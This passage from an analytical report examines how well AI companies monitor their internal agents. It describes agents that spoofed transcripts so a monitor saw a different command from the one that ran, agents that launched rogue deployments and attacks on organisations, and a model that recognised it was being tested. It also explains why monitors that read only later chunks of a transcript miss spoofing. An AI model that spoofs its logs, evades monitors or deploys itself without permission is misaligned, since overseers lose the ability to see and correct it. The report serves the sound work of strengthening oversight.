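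One technique made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In a small test, the transcript showed a command that should print "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small and obvious, though it could not rule out more skilful ones. It also missed some known cases, including spoofing by the agent that had started the main message board. METR thinks it missed them mainly because spoofing is often complex and happens in background processes, which are hard for Sol to follow.

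A monitor could reason well and still be wrong about what the agent did if the transcript it reads is spoofed. The steps that set up the spoofing appear in the transcript, so a monitor that reads the entire run can notice them, but one that receives only a later chunk would see nothing unusual. A separate record of what the computer ran, kept where the agent can't alter it, would be better protection.

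Henry observes that neither METR nor OpenAI reported examining the main model's activations, another possible source of evidence, which left the investigators largely dependent on what the agents had written. METR also could not question the model afterwards, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible security measure, but it made it impossible to test explanations of the agents' behaviour on the model itself.

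### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has used models' internal activity both to monitor them in production and to check its test results. Henry describes an experiment from the company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Researchers gave the model 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said it suspected a test.

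The researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. One came from the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for "The following is a real scenario". When they shifted the activations away from such directions, the model mentioned its suspicion less often. With some directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Shifting the activations in random directions had neither effect.

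Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that the model had been scheming. Even the altered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases. But a monitor that looked only at behaviour in the original test would have reported a rate of zero, and a developer might have expected the same rate in real use.

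Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been more cautious about what such tools can do for monitoring. It wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length, a description that fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, still argues that reading internal activity is worthwhile as one layer among several, even if it misses many things. As with a panel of monitors, the layer has to pick up some signal and make different mistakes from the others.

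Both companies, along with Meta and OpenAI, took part in an assessment that METR published in May 2026. Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR also analysed 44 documented incidents, and judged that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (running without the company's permission).

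The 80% figure measures how well monitors do on the cases they are given, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures for its internal traffic. A company with excellent monitors might still run them on too little of its work. Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, have led to real attacks. The company disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

### Claims for outsiders to test

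In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, proposed six claims about monitoring for independent evaluators to test while working inside an AI company. Three of them are central to whether anyone would notice an agent going wrong:

- **Coverage:** the company has monitors wherever it uses AI internally.
- **Capability:** the monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company.
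- **Trust:** the company can trust the monitors themselves.

The proposal covers whether the company would notice an agent subverting a monitor and would disclose the incident appropriately. It deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other forms of containment, because whether the agent could do any damage is a separate question.

A weakness in any of the three can make strength in the others worthless. As a rough approximation:

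share of misbehaviour noticed = share of work monitored × catch rate × share of catches honestly reported

If monitors cover 75% to 94% of work, as METR estimates, catch 80% of the misbehaviour they see, as they did in artificial scenarios, and always report it honestly, people would learn of 60% to 75% of misbehaviour. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different studies. It also assumes that misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. In the Hugging Face incident, coverage was zero, so a better monitor would have made no difference.

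OpenAI's published figures do not support the coverage claim for the period before 21 July. The March figure of less than 0.1% came close to it, but METR estimated much lower coverage, and a major attack took place in an unmonitored evaluation. OpenAI was expanding the system during METR's study, which did not establish how much the expanded system covered. The claim may be true now, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

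The evidence partly supports the capability claim. Monitors catch most misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and OpenAI's monitor found all the incidents that its employees had reported. The company's belief that it would have caught the July attack in time is also some evidence, particularly if it tested the monitor on records of the attack. A miss rate for real work, along with the number of unflagged transcripts people checked to obtain it, would be much stronger evidence.

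The published figures provide almost no evidence that monitors can be trusted. Counts of flagged behaviour leave out anything a monitor saw but withheld. Companies often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, so a monitor may share both mistakes and motives with the agents it watches. METR had to rely on Sol to investigate an attack in which other copies of Sol had taken part. Hall and Thompson asked whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, but they focused first on accuracy and have only begun to study that question.

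Monitoring also affects what a company can say about its models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, models never attempted it in internal use, and the developer would detect models reasoning about it. The third claim can't be stronger than the monitoring behind it. If a quarter of the work had no monitor, a record with no attempts would show at most that nobody saw one in the other three quarters.

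Outside evaluators have started to gain the access they would need. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should be able to tell when a reassuring result came from restricted access.

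*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that developers host such assessments continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. It recommends starting with internal agent monitoring, agents' permissions and the alignment of the models. Rein and Kaufman's exercise is a good argument for continuous access, because it lasted three weeks and OpenAI was already changing the system while they were studying it.
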